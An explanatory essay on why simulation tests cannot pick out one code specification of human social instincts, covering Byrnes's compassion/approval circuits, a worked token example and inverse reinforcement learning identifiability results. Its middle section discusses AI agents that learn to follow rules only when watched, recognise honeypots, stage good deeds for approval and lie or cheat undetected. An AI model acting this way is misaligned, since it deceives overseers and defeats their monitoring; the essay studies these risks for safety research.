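# Why Simulation Tests Cannot Single Out One Specification of Human Social Instincts

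## Social-instinct specifications and how a simulation would test them

Social instincts are reactions and drives, set by the genes, that contribute to social behaviour such as compassion, friendship, spite and the wish to be liked. Some researchers in AI safety, which tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, want to write these instincts as code. They hope that an artificial agent with human-like instincts, learning about the world much as a child does, would come to care about people much as people care about each other. A specification is an account of a set of social instincts that is exact enough to run as a program. Researchers may write rival specifications of the same instincts. To choose between them, they could install each one in an agent, let the agents grow up in a simulated world, and watch what they do.

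Much of the current work on the idea comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the non-profit Astera Institute. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out one candidate specification in some detail, and a third version appeared in May 2026 as a preprint of the same title.

### The learning part of the brain and the steering part

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) starts life with random connections and acquires everything it knows by learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific circuits laid out by the genome, which make pain bad and make eating good when one is hungry. In terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, the Steering Subsystem holds the brain's reward function, the fixed rule that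 turns what happens to an agent, or inside it, into a reward signal. Byrnes thinks it contains dozens of innate drives, including the social instincts. Not all neuroscientists accept this picture. In the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes acknowledges that the claim that brains run on reinforcement learning is controversial, and attributes much of the dispute to how broadly people define the term.

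Social instincts are harder to fit into this scheme than hunger, because the body can signal an empty stomach directly. If the cortex learns everything from scratch, its knowledge is a huge store of unlabelled patterns, and the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern in a particular person's cortex will represent "my friend is upset". Yet that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and most of the mechanisms in his specification are meant to get around it.

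Byrnes is interested in this question because he expects that someone may build a general-purpose AI that works by algorithms similar to the brain's. The designers would then have to choose its reward function, which takes very little code but has very large effects. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, which becomes superb at winning board games if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superb at losing them if someone swaps the two numbers. Byrnes thinks that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody knows the right one. The human reward function sometimes produces compassion and respect for norms, so he proposes to find out how it does this and use the answer as a starting point. The designers could then edit the result, for instance by weakening whatever circuit produces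 jealousy.

Under this plan, nobody writes the AI's goals in directly, so confidence in the AI depends on understanding the process that forms them. Byrnes insists that this process has two inputs, innate instincts and life experience. A good upbringing is not enough without the right instincts, since a wolf raised in a loving family is still a wolf. The right instincts may also produce unexpected goals if the upbringing is strange, and he thinks an AI's upbringing would almost certainly be strange by human standards.

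### What a candidate looks like

Byrnes's specification starts with a signal in the Steering Subsystem that he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to a face, a voice, a way of walking or a touch, and any one of them can switch the signal on.

Detectors of this kind work only when the other person is present. To cover absent people, Byrnes adds what he calls short-term predictors, small learning circuits that take input from the cortex and learn to predict a reaction of the Steering Subsystem. In his spider example, the brainstem detects something skittering and triggers a jolt of arousal, and a predictor learns which concepts were active in the cortex at that moment. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind you is enough for the predictor to trigger the jolt by itself. In the same way, thinking about a friend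 who is far away turns on the "thinking of a conspecific" signal.

In the next step, the circuit registers what the other person feels. One predictor learns the link between the cortex's representation of bodily feelings and one's own actual state, such as displeasure. It learns only while one is attending to one's own body. When Zoe walks in, the conspecific signal comes on and cuts attention to one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The cortex's representation of feelings then settles on whatever fits the current object of thought, which is Zoe. If she looks miserable, the predictor gives the output it would give for one's own misery. Because the conspecific signal is on while the predictor indicates displeasure, the Steering Subsystem can register that the other person seems to be feeling displeasure. If the predictor kept learning during such moments, it would gradually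 stop responding to Zoe's misery, because her misery does not predict one's own.

What the Steering Subsystem does with this information depends on a further variable, which Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If Zoe counts as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces positive reward and her displeasure negative reward. If she counts as an enemy, the signs flip. He calls the whole arrangement the compassion/spite circuit. Physiological arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake with this person, scales the result up or down. Leaving aside how each quantity comes about, one can compress the circuit into a line:

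r = c × a × f × p

Here c is 1 when the conspecific signal is on and 0 otherwise, a is the arousal, f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and p is the pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative) that the other person seems to feel. A friend in distress with p = −2 and a = 1.5 gives a reward of −3, and an enemy in the same distress gives +3. The formula simplifies Byrnes's diagrams, but it shows how exact a specification must be to run in a simulation, and where his account is still incomplete. For instance, he does not derive f, but leaves it to other social instincts that he has yet to work out.

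The same circuit also produces a wish to be liked, without any additions. Other people trigger the conspecific detectors most strongly when they turn towards us, catch our eye or say hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. So the circuit fires most when the pleasure or displeasure it detects is about us. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups and names a reward after each.

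| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes a person want friends to be happy and not to suffer. Approval Reward makes a person want friends and people they admire to think well of them. The code contains a single circuit for both, and the two names describe clusters of situations in a person's life. How strong each becomes therefore depends partly on the situations the person encounters. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts reliably to eye contact. He predicts that she would end up caring more about being liked than about others' welfare.

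### What would count as success, and how rivals arise

Byrnes wants a finished answer to be "legible pseudocode", a program outline that a person can read. It must fit observed behaviour (including everyday experience), what evolution would plausibly have favoured, and a neuroscientific account of how actual neurons carry it out. A simulated world produces only behaviour, so a simulation can directly test only the first of these.

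He says this work is unfinished. He is very sure of the learning/steering division, the conspecific detectors and the short-term predictors, and fairly comfortable with the mechanism for reading feelings. He calls the specific instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". In the discussion under *Social drives 2* (2025), he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neuron groups behind the friend/enemy parameter.

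This leaves room for many rival specifications, including some from Byrnes himself. He once held that Zoe's admiration is rewarding in proportion to how much one admires Zoe. The 2024 sketch instead makes the reward proportional to how high-stakes dealings with her feel. Written as code, these are two different reward functions, but he notes that their predictions overlap because people we admire tend to be people with whom a lot is at stake. He prefers the newer rule because it better fits ordinary life, where a compliment from a boss one likes only mildly can still make one's day. The scaling by arousal might also belong to this circuit alone or apply to everything good and bad. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes concedes that two, three or seven separate circuits could just as well have produced the social behaviour he attributes to one.

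### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

We need a few terms to say what it means for such rivals to behave alike. Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben across the road, struggling with heavy shopping bags. That situation is the state. Her possible actions are to offer help or walk on. The transition dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. They are usually written P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, if Ana offers help, Ben might be relieved with probability 0.9 and wave her away with probability 0.1.

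The reward function assigns a number to each event. Suppose Ana gets −1 for the effort of crossing the road, 3 a moment later when Ben is relieved, and 0 for everything else. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, helping is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 1.43, and walking on is worth 0.

The value function is the agent's learned estimate of such totals, the sum of expected future rewards, each multiplied by γ for every step of delay. Ana's experience with friends and bags has left her with a feeling that helping is the better plan, without her doing the arithmetic. Her policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which she picks an action in each state; perhaps she helps 95% of the time. An outside observer sees the state and the action but not the reward, and Ana's best choice would be the same if Ben's relief were worth 4 instead of 3. Reward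 identifiability is the extent to which observed behaviour determines the reward function behind it.

In textbook examples, the reward usually depends only on the outside world, but in Byrnes's account a thought can bring a reward. Someone who realises an hour late that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets the reward then, while sitting alone. The state of a social-instinct agent must therefore include its thoughts as well as its surroundings, and an observer can film only the surroundings.

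### The test, step by step

The tester codes a specification as the reward function of an agent that has not yet learned anything. The tester then puts the agent in a simulated world with different places and other agents, gives it needs such as food and water, and runs the simulation long enough for it to grow up. The test regime consists of all the situations, partners and time spans in which the tester observes agents built from the candidate specifications. Deployment is everything an agent encounters afterwards.

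The agent then lives in the simulated world, where it learns concepts, its short-term predictors link some of those concepts to the innate reactions, and its value function develops from the rewards. Since upbringing matters as much as Byrnes says, a fair comparison uses the same learning algorithm and the same worlds for every candidate specification. It also requires many runs per candidate, because chance events early in life can make two identical agents develop differently.

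Throughout the simulation, the tester records the agents' behaviour, such as who shares food, who helps whom and who seeks company. The tester then compares the behaviour each candidate specification produces with that of the other candidates and with that of humans, who did not grow up in a simulation, and rejects any candidate whose agents behave unlike humans. Byrnes considers tests in a closed environment useful evidence, but doubts they would be enough on their own to establish safety.

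Any single run may be a fluke, so we have to compare the distributions of behaviour that two candidates, R₁ and R₂, produce. In each world e of the test regime, each candidate, combined with the shared learning algorithm, determines the probability of every possible record of behaviour. R₁ and R₂ are exactly behaviourally indistinguishable if these probabilities are identical in every world of the regime.

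Exact equality is rare in practice, so a weaker notion is usually more useful. Candidates are approximately indistinguishable when their distributions are too close for the available data to separate. The total variation distance measures this closeness as the largest difference between an event's probability under R₁ and under R₂, over all events that a record could show. If the distance is at most ε in every world, a judge who sees one run and must guess which of two equally likely candidates produced it can be right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time. Over n independent runs, the distance grows to at most n × ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 runs, it is at most 0.1, so even an ideal judge is right no more than 55% of the time. Exact and approximate indistinguishability are both relative to a test regime, and neither limits how far the candidates may diverge in deployment.

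### How far the testing has got

The closest project to this programme is aintelope, which a small group of volunteers announced in 2022 in response to Byrnes's call for research. They planned to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in one agent, and then that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour in simulated groups. They had already collected more than 60 candidate instincts. The group's *aintelope project update*, from early 2024, describes a simulated savanna, work on agents with several instincts, and a Foresight Institute grant that paid two members from September 2023 to February 2024. It mentions experiments on fast learning and alignment but doesn't give their results.

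Those two members then published *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö 2024, revised July 2025), a set of test worlds with eight main benchmarks on a grid of squares. Several give the agent bodily needs with upper and lower limits, so that too much food loses the agent points just as too little does, and surplus food does not make up for thirst. In another, food grows back slowly, or not at all once the agent has eaten everything. In the sharing benchmark, an agent earns a cooperation score each time it lets another agent reach the resources. Training and testing use different random layouts to guard against agents that merely memorise the map.

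The design builds on *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small worlds from DeepMind. Each world has a performance function that the agent never sees, so the tester can measure good conduct separately from reward. A test of social instincts would need the same separation.

This work is still far from being able to choose between specifications. The point for letting someone else eat is a rule that the designers attach to the environment, and it involves no conspecific signal, no distinction between friend and enemy, and no reading of another's feelings. An agent that does well shows that it can learn to share, but not what drives human sharing. The aintelope project also aims to test whether instincts can produce prosocial behaviour at all, and comparing two versions of the same instinct would be a further step.

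A simulated agent has already compared well with a living animal outside social behaviour. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a virtual zebrafish can teach us about autonomous AI* (2026) describes a virtual zebrafish with a drive modelled on animal curiosity. Without prior training, it behaved like a real zebrafish and reproduced animal-like brain activity. Curiosity is a simpler target than compassion because it does not require the agent to work out what anyone else feels. The comparison also used evidence from brain activity, which a purely behavioural test of social instincts would lack.

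Suppose the simulations improve, and someone runs Byrnes's older and newer rules about admiration through the same set of worlds. Agents of both kinds seek praise from the same people, help the same friends and resemble humans about equally well. The two programs are still different, but these tests would not show which one better describes human social instincts.

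## Two specifications that differ only when no one is watching

An invented example shows how two reward functions can pass the same test and then behave in opposite ways. An agent holds one token. It can keep the token for a reward of 1, or give it to a partner, who benefits. Under Candidate S (for sympathy), the reward is 2 whenever the partner benefits. Under Candidate A (for approval), the reward is 2 only if someone in the simulated world sees the gift. These are crude versions of Byrnes's Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward that leave out thoughts and feelings.

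The agent does not always pick the better option. It follows a softmax rule, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

probability of giving = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward for giving − reward for keeping)))

The inverse temperature β sets how closely the agent follows the difference. With β = 0 it picks each option half the time, and with a very large β it takes the better option nearly every time. Here β = 2.

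If someone sees every gift, both candidates assign a reward of 2 to giving and 1 to keeping. The difference is 1, so agents of both kinds give with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.881. More data will not help the tester tell the candidates apart, because they assign the same rewards in every situation the test contains.

Now suppose that onlookers see only 95% of gifts, and the agent cannot tell in advance which ones. S-agents still give 88.1% of the time. Under A, a gift brings 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 on average, the difference falls to 0.9, and the probability becomes 1/(1 + e^−1.8) = 0.858. To find out how many choices a tester needs to notice this gap, we can use the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

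n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.8808 and p₂ = 0.8581, the numerator is 7.85 × 0.2267 = 1.78 and the denominator is 0.02265² = 0.000513, so the tester needs about 3,470 independent choices from each agent. If onlookers see 99% of gifts, the gap shrinks to 0.43 percentage points and the number needed rises to about 92,000.

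If nobody ever sees a gift, A assigns no reward to giving. The reward for giving is then 1 lower than the reward for not giving, a difference of −1, so A-agents give only 1/(1 + e^2) = 11.9% of the time, while S-agents still give 88.1% of the time. Ten such choices from each agent would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the test regime leaves out unseen gifts, running the simulation longer will not show which candidate is which.

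### Lying and getting caught lying

Byrnes makes the same point about training AI in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He argues that a penalty for lies and theft works out, in training, as a penalty for being found out, because supervisors can only punish what they notice. An agent learns to follow a rule by sometimes breaking it, and supervisors will miss some breaches, especially borderline ones. Byrnes expects the agent's motivation to settle on "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", because that fits the rewards more consistently than "follow the rules".

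The token example has the same structure. Designers who want S but can reward only the gifts they see have installed A. This is easy to miss in a simulation, where the code can read whether the partner benefited and set the reward accordingly. Outside the simulation, somebody or something has to observe the benefit before it can be rewarded.

Byrnes gives another example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would develop a "desire to be noticed following the rules", rather than the pride in following them that one might hope for, and would be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

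He calls a reward function "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings, if it depends only on visible actions, behaviour or the state of the world. The definition covers the score in a video game and the usual way of training chatbots with human feedback, in which a second model, trained on examples of good and bad answers, scores the chatbot's text. S and A are also behaviorist, since S depends on the partner's benefit and A on an onlooker.

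A non-behaviorist reward function also takes input from what happens inside the agent. The standard example in the AI literature is a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for encountering something new to it. Byrnes thinks that human drives for sociality, morality and self-image are also non-behaviorist. He regards the short-term predictors in his specification as a rudimentary way of reading thoughts.

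### Pride as a reward for imagined approval

Candidate A therefore differs from Byrnes's Approval Reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes how a person who does something admirable can get some reward immediately by imagining a friend or idol finding out. He calls this a "faint echo" of the reward for impressing someone who is present, but it is easy to get. He would not be surprised if a typical person thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day. The resulting feeling is sometimes called pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel a little of it when you put on a pair, even alone in your bedroom.

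According to Byrnes, such a habit persists even though imagined friends never deliver any actual praise, because the short-term predictors feed into the reward. As with the unseen spider, merely thinking of a friend's approval triggers a real reward signal each time, so learning maintains the habit.

Some psychologists have reached a similar view of pride from evolutionary theory. In an article by Estrada for the University of California, Santa Barbara, Daniel Sznycer of the University of Montreal calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts others value. Sznycer's co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people cannot rely on finding out afterwards what brings approval. This supports the idea that people anticipate approval, but it does not show whether the reward comes from a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes.

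Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how human social instincts differ from a behaviorist reward. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. If he presses it, a distant alien gets an annoying mote of dust in its eye, and 100,000 humans never contract HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. The offer gets worse each day, and by day 10 the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although again nobody would know. An AI with a behaviorist reward function goes through a similar series when it breaks small rules undetected, gains by it, and moves on to bigger ones. Byrnes expects the AI to slide into worse acts and the person not to. On his account, the person's own reward function responds to their thoughts about what they are doing, so even a secret act has consequences for them.

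We add a candidate P (for pride) to the token example. P assigns a value of 2 to a gift that someone sees. When no one sees it, imagined approval is worth 60% of real approval, so P assigns 1.2. The 60% is invented, like the tokens, and the phrase "faint echo" suggests that Byrnes would put it lower. Unwatched, a P-agent faces a difference of 0.2 and gives 1/(1 + e^−0.4) = 59.9% of the time.

Suppose next that keeping the token is worth 1.5 instead of 1. For unwatched S-agents, giving is then worth 0.5 more than keeping, so they give 1/(1 + e^−1) = 73.1% of the time. For unwatched P-agents, giving is worth 0.3 less than keeping, so they give 1/(1 + e^0.6) = 35.4% of the time.

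| Situation | S gives | A gives | P gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gift seen, keeping pays 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 95% of gifts seen, agent cannot tell which, keeping pays 1 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 87.2% |
| No gift seen, keeping pays 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 59.9% |
| Every gift seen, keeping pays 1.5 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| No gift seen, keeping pays 1.5 | 73.1% | 4.7% | 35.4% |

A-agents stop giving as soon as they are alone. P-agents and S-agents both usually keep giving, so a test of whether an agent is usually generous in private would pass both. Only one of them still usually gives in private when the temptation is larger. If 95% of gifts are seen, separating S from P would take about 22,700 choices per agent, more than six times as many as separating S from A.

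P can also be adjusted to fit a result it failed to predict. Let k be the worth of imagined approval, so that P assigns a reward of 2k to an unseen gift. If the tester finds that people give 70% of the time when alone, S, A, and P with k = 0.6 all fail, but P with k = 0.71 fits. Some value of k between 0 and 1 will fit any rate from 11.9% to 88.1%. Experiments in which people give less when unobserved, which come up later, would therefore be compatible with P but only weak evidence for it.

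Changing the stakes tests P harder, because k is already fixed and P has to fit a new number. But even if P with k = 0.6 passes, candidate M would pass too. M gives a reward of 1.2 for the partner's benefit and another 0.8 if someone sees the gift. This adds up to 2 for a seen gift and 1.2 for an unseen one, the same as under P, so the two match in every row of the table and at any stakes. Yet only M includes genuine concern for the partner. To separate them, the tester has to think of a different situation, such as a token that the agent knows is useless to the partner but onlookers think is valuable. Giving it away in public brings a reward of 0.8 under M and 2 under P, so M-agents would do it 40.1% of the time and P-agents 88.1%.

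### Objections to the argument about getting caught

Byrnes doubts that a supervisor could make an agent dislike sneaky behaviour altogether by catching it often, for example with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. He gives the example of a prisoner who was harshly punished for a few escape attempts. During a later riot, the guards are dead, the door is open and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that will not send them back. Nobody expects him to stay in his cell because he has learned not to want freedom. Byrnes thinks the agent would have separate concepts for breaking rules and getting away with it, which it likes, and for breaking rules and getting caught. A honeypot teaches it that a particular opportunity belonged to the second group. Similarly, he says, buying a bad scone teaches you about that scone but doesn't change your taste for good ones.

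He still recommends honeypots as a sanity check, though he expects very powerful AIs to recognise them. In the token test, a capable A-agent might therefore assume that the tester is watching a supposedly private room in the simulation, and so give tokens there.

Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules except when nobody will find out", and learning systems may favour simple rules. Byrnes answers that these systems already learn exceptions when the exceptions earn more reward. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He thinks that simplicity matters only where there is no evidence, and his agent has evidence because it has broken rules before without being caught. His reply does not apply to a test in which the agent is always watched, because an A-agent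 that has never made an unseen gift has no evidence about such gifts. Simplicity could well determine what it has learned to value in that case.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training will favour reasoning aimed explicitly at getting reward over behaviour that happens to earn reward without any thought of it. In the model, reward-directed reasoning can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. So a head start for the simpler motive may not last, though real trained systems may differ from the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a variety of related motives plausible. A tester who has ruled out one bad motive may therefore still have several others to rule out.

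Several remaining objections concern the supervisor. Byrnes thinks an agent that can fool a person can also fool a reward model trained on many labelled examples, and that such a model may give strange outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would help, but it would also punish new ideas. He accepts that keeping an AI too incompetent to scheme would work in principle, but doubts that such an AI would help much in making the world safe from stronger ones.

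People train chatbots with human feedback all the time without producing anything that wants to escape and seize power. In July 2025, Byrnes argued that this is because chatbots get most of their ability from imitating text, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is too weak to produce clever plans. He is less reassured by newer models that learn from tasks with checkable answers, which have often lied and cheated. Developers can train away obvious lies, but he does not count this as progress on the lies that nobody notices.

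In the comments under the article, a reader whom Byrnes calls Rohin argues that rewards depend on what the agent did over some limited period, which is currently short. Secret power-seeking should then appeal to the agent only if it benefits it within that period. Byrnes replies that human planning has no such limit, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another reader expects the period to grow to a year or even ten, because the most valuable tasks take that long. Rohin thinks Byrnes's argument supports "this might happen" and not "this is doomed".

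He also objects to the demand for perfect supervision, arguing that the supervisors, which may include other AI systems, only have to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes responds that he claims only that the agent would love to break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it, not that it ever will be sure. Similarly, a small child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to outer space, and it is easy to stop him from going but very hard to stop him from wanting to.

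The second row of the table is consistent with both positions. With 95% of gifts seen, A-agents behave almost like S-agents, which is the kind of good-enough supervision Rohin has in mind. But this holds only if the agent doesn't know which gifts go unseen. Once it can tell, the same A-agent gives 88.1% of the time in company and 11.9% of the time alone. Whether supervision is good enough therefore depends largely on whether a capable agent can tell when no one is watching. Byrnes expects that it can, but the exchange doesn't settle this.

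The plan to copy human instincts faces a further objection. One reader asks whether the pessimistic argument also applies to rewards that read thoughts, since an imperfect reading of sincerity would teach the agent to produce whatever inner pattern counts as sincere. Byrnes partly agrees, and says the argument does apply to curiosity, which is a non-behaviorist drive. Under *6 reasons*, another reader worries that an AI could modify its own internal source of approval, which people cannot easily do. Byrnes says he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI, but no proof that it cannot.

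People may be able to do this too. A third reader reports replacing the imagined approver in their head with a fictional character they chose, and then starting to feel pride in selfish acts. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it points to a gap in P as well, because P needs to specify whose approval the agent imagines. Two versions of P that differ on this could give the same results in every simulated world where the agent admires the people around it.

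### What can separate rivals after testing

The token example and Byrnes's cases suggest several ways in which candidates that matched in a test regime can diverge in deployment.

- The agent may act unseen. This separates S from A immediately, and it can happen without anyone planning it, for instance if an agent works faster than people can check.
- The stakes may rise. When nobody is watching, S-agents favour giving until keeping pays 2, P-agents until it pays 1.2, and A-agents never do if keeping pays anything at all. Every keeping reward between 1.2 and 2 puts S and P on opposite sides. Raising the stakes in front of an audience separates none of them.
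- The agent may get new options. Suppose it learns to stage a gift, so that onlookers approve while it keeps the token. This brings 3 under A (1 for the token and 2 for the approval) and only 1 under S. Choosing among giving, keeping and staging by the same softmax rule, A-agents stage a gift 86.7% of the time and S-agents 10.7% of the time. Byrnes's more alarming example is an AI that gets positive feedback from people by kidnapping their families.
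- The dynamics of the world may change. If half of all tokens get lost on the way to the partner after onlookers have seen the agent hand them over, giving is still worth 2 under A but only 1 under S, and S-agents drop to 50%.
- The agent may go on learning. An A-agent that grew up among onlookers may have come to value giving for its own sake and may keep it up for a while when alone. As *Social drives 1* notes, desires that fail to predict reward get unlearned, so the difference between A and S might appear only some time after the onlookers have gone.

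## Reward differences that behaviour does not reveal

The S-agents and A-agents in the token example behaved alike because the test left out the situations in which their rewards differ. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour even though they differ in situations that the test includes. Researchers have worked out exactly which ones do so for several kinds of agent, mostly in work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. An engineer who only wants a machine to imitate a skill does not need the demonstrator's true reward function, so long as the imitation works. A researcher who wants to understand what motivates an agent does need it, as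 does anyone trying to write down human social instincts.

### The zero reward and potential shaping

Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that behaviour does not determine the reward. If an agent gets a reward of 0 whatever it does, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward fits any behaviour, from constant generosity to constant theft. Ng and Russell described the whole set of reward functions that fit a given policy, then added rules of thumb for choosing among them. One rule, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, penalises reward functions that are non-zero in many states, so a heavier penalty gives a simpler reward function. The choice therefore depends on the rule as well as the behaviour, and human instincts need not be simple.

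The zero reward is easier to reject if the agent's mistakes follow a regular pattern. Under the softmax rule, an agent with a reward of 0 for everything gives its token away half the time, so an agent that gives 88.1% of the time must have some other reward function. However, the frequency depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so a difference of 1 with β = 2 produces the same behaviour as a difference of 2 with β = 1. A tester who builds the agents knows β because they set it, but nobody knows the equivalent number for people.

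Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious family of changes, now known as potential shaping. A potential, written Φ, assigns any number one likes to each state. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ then gets an extra term:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that Φ is 1 while Ana's friend Ben is cheerful and 0 while he is sad, and that γ is 0.9. Ana gets an extra 0.9 when she cheers him up and loses 1 when she lets his mood sink. She loses 0.1 for each step he stays cheerful and gets nothing extra while he stays sad. If Ben starts out cheerful and Ana leaves him that way for two steps, her extra rewards come to −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.19. If she instead upsets him and then consoles him, they come to −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19.

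The totals agree because the terms for the states in between cancel out. Over two steps the extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which equals γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). Over n steps they add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and γⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so in the long run every plan that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). The ranking of the plans therefore doesn't change, and the best choices are the same with or without this extra sensitivity to Ben's moods.

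This only works if Ana loses reward when she lets his mood sink. If she gets a bonus of 1 whenever she cheers him up and never a deduction, leaving him cheerful earns her nothing, while repeatedly upsetting and consoling him earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tried one such reward on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. The agents got a bonus for every step towards the goal and no deduction for steps away from it. They did not learn the task in any of 20 runs.

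Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may lead to a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the world. Testing only in particular worlds amounts to a very strong assumption of this kind, so many more changes can go unnoticed.

### What each kind of observation can settle

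In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogued the changes to a reward function that go unnoticed in one fixed world. They treat a data source as a function that turns a reward function into observations, such as the policy of an agent with that reward. Reward functions that produce the same observations belong to the same group, and no amount of data from that source can separate them. They call this division into groups an invariance partition.

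They also describe the purpose as a function, which takes a reward function and returns whatever somebody wants to compute, such as the best policy. A purpose tolerates the ambiguity of the data if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. For social instincts, the data are the behaviour in the test regime and the purpose is to get the right behaviour in deployment. So a test would be good enough if any two specifications that produce the same behaviour in the test regime also did so in deployment, even if the tester never learned which was the true one.

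The size of the groups depends on how well the agent chooses. An agent that always makes a best choice reveals little. Its policy determines the reward function only up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. These include every change that keeps the same best actions in every state. Formally, there must be some function Ψ, which plays the part of a value function, such that under the new reward

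expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were best under the old reward. With the cost and discount used earlier, a flawless Ana helps Ben with his bags whenever his relief is worth more than about 1.23 to her, so her behaviour would not show whether she was mildly kind or devoted. The result also assumes that an agent with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. Without that assumption, an observer cannot tell whether an action the agent never takes is worse or just as good, and the zero reward fits everything again.

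A softmax agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward function. With β = 2, Ana helps 94.6% of the time if Ben's relief is worth 3 and 98.9% of the time if it is worth 4. Skalse and colleagues analyse two kinds of softmax agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action by how well things would go if it acted perfectly from then on, while a maximal causal entropy agent takes its own future randomness into account. Both policies determine the reward function up to the same two kinds of change, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The proof uses the fact that a softmax choice stays the same if every option in a state becomes better or worse by the same amount, and changes otherwise. Potential shaping lowers the worth of every option in state s by Φ(s), so it leaves the policy unchanged. S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state, moves reward between the possible outcomes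 of an action without changing the action's average reward.

In practice, a tester sees recorded behaviour, not the policy itself, and the records contain only situations that the agent can get into. The reward can therefore take any value for events that never come up, which Skalse and colleagues call a mask of unreachable transitions. Candidates S and A differ in exactly this way in a world where somebody sees every gift. Records also cannot show how an agent would react to a friend's death in a simulation where nobody dies, or to complete power over another agent in a simulation where all agents are equally strong. A flawless agent's behaviour leaves even more of the reward undetermined, because the agent avoids many situations that it could reach. If it never starts a quarrel, the rewards it would get during one can take almost any value, provided that starting one stays unattractive.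 *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these limits from worlds with finitely many states to very general ones. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes on events that have zero probability under the agent's own policy.

All these theorems assume unlimited data, so they describe what remains unknown after a perfect test.

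### A reward for typical behaviour

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a single formula covers every reward function that fits a softmax policy π. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves it in roughly this form, with λ standing for 1/β:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected value of v(s′)

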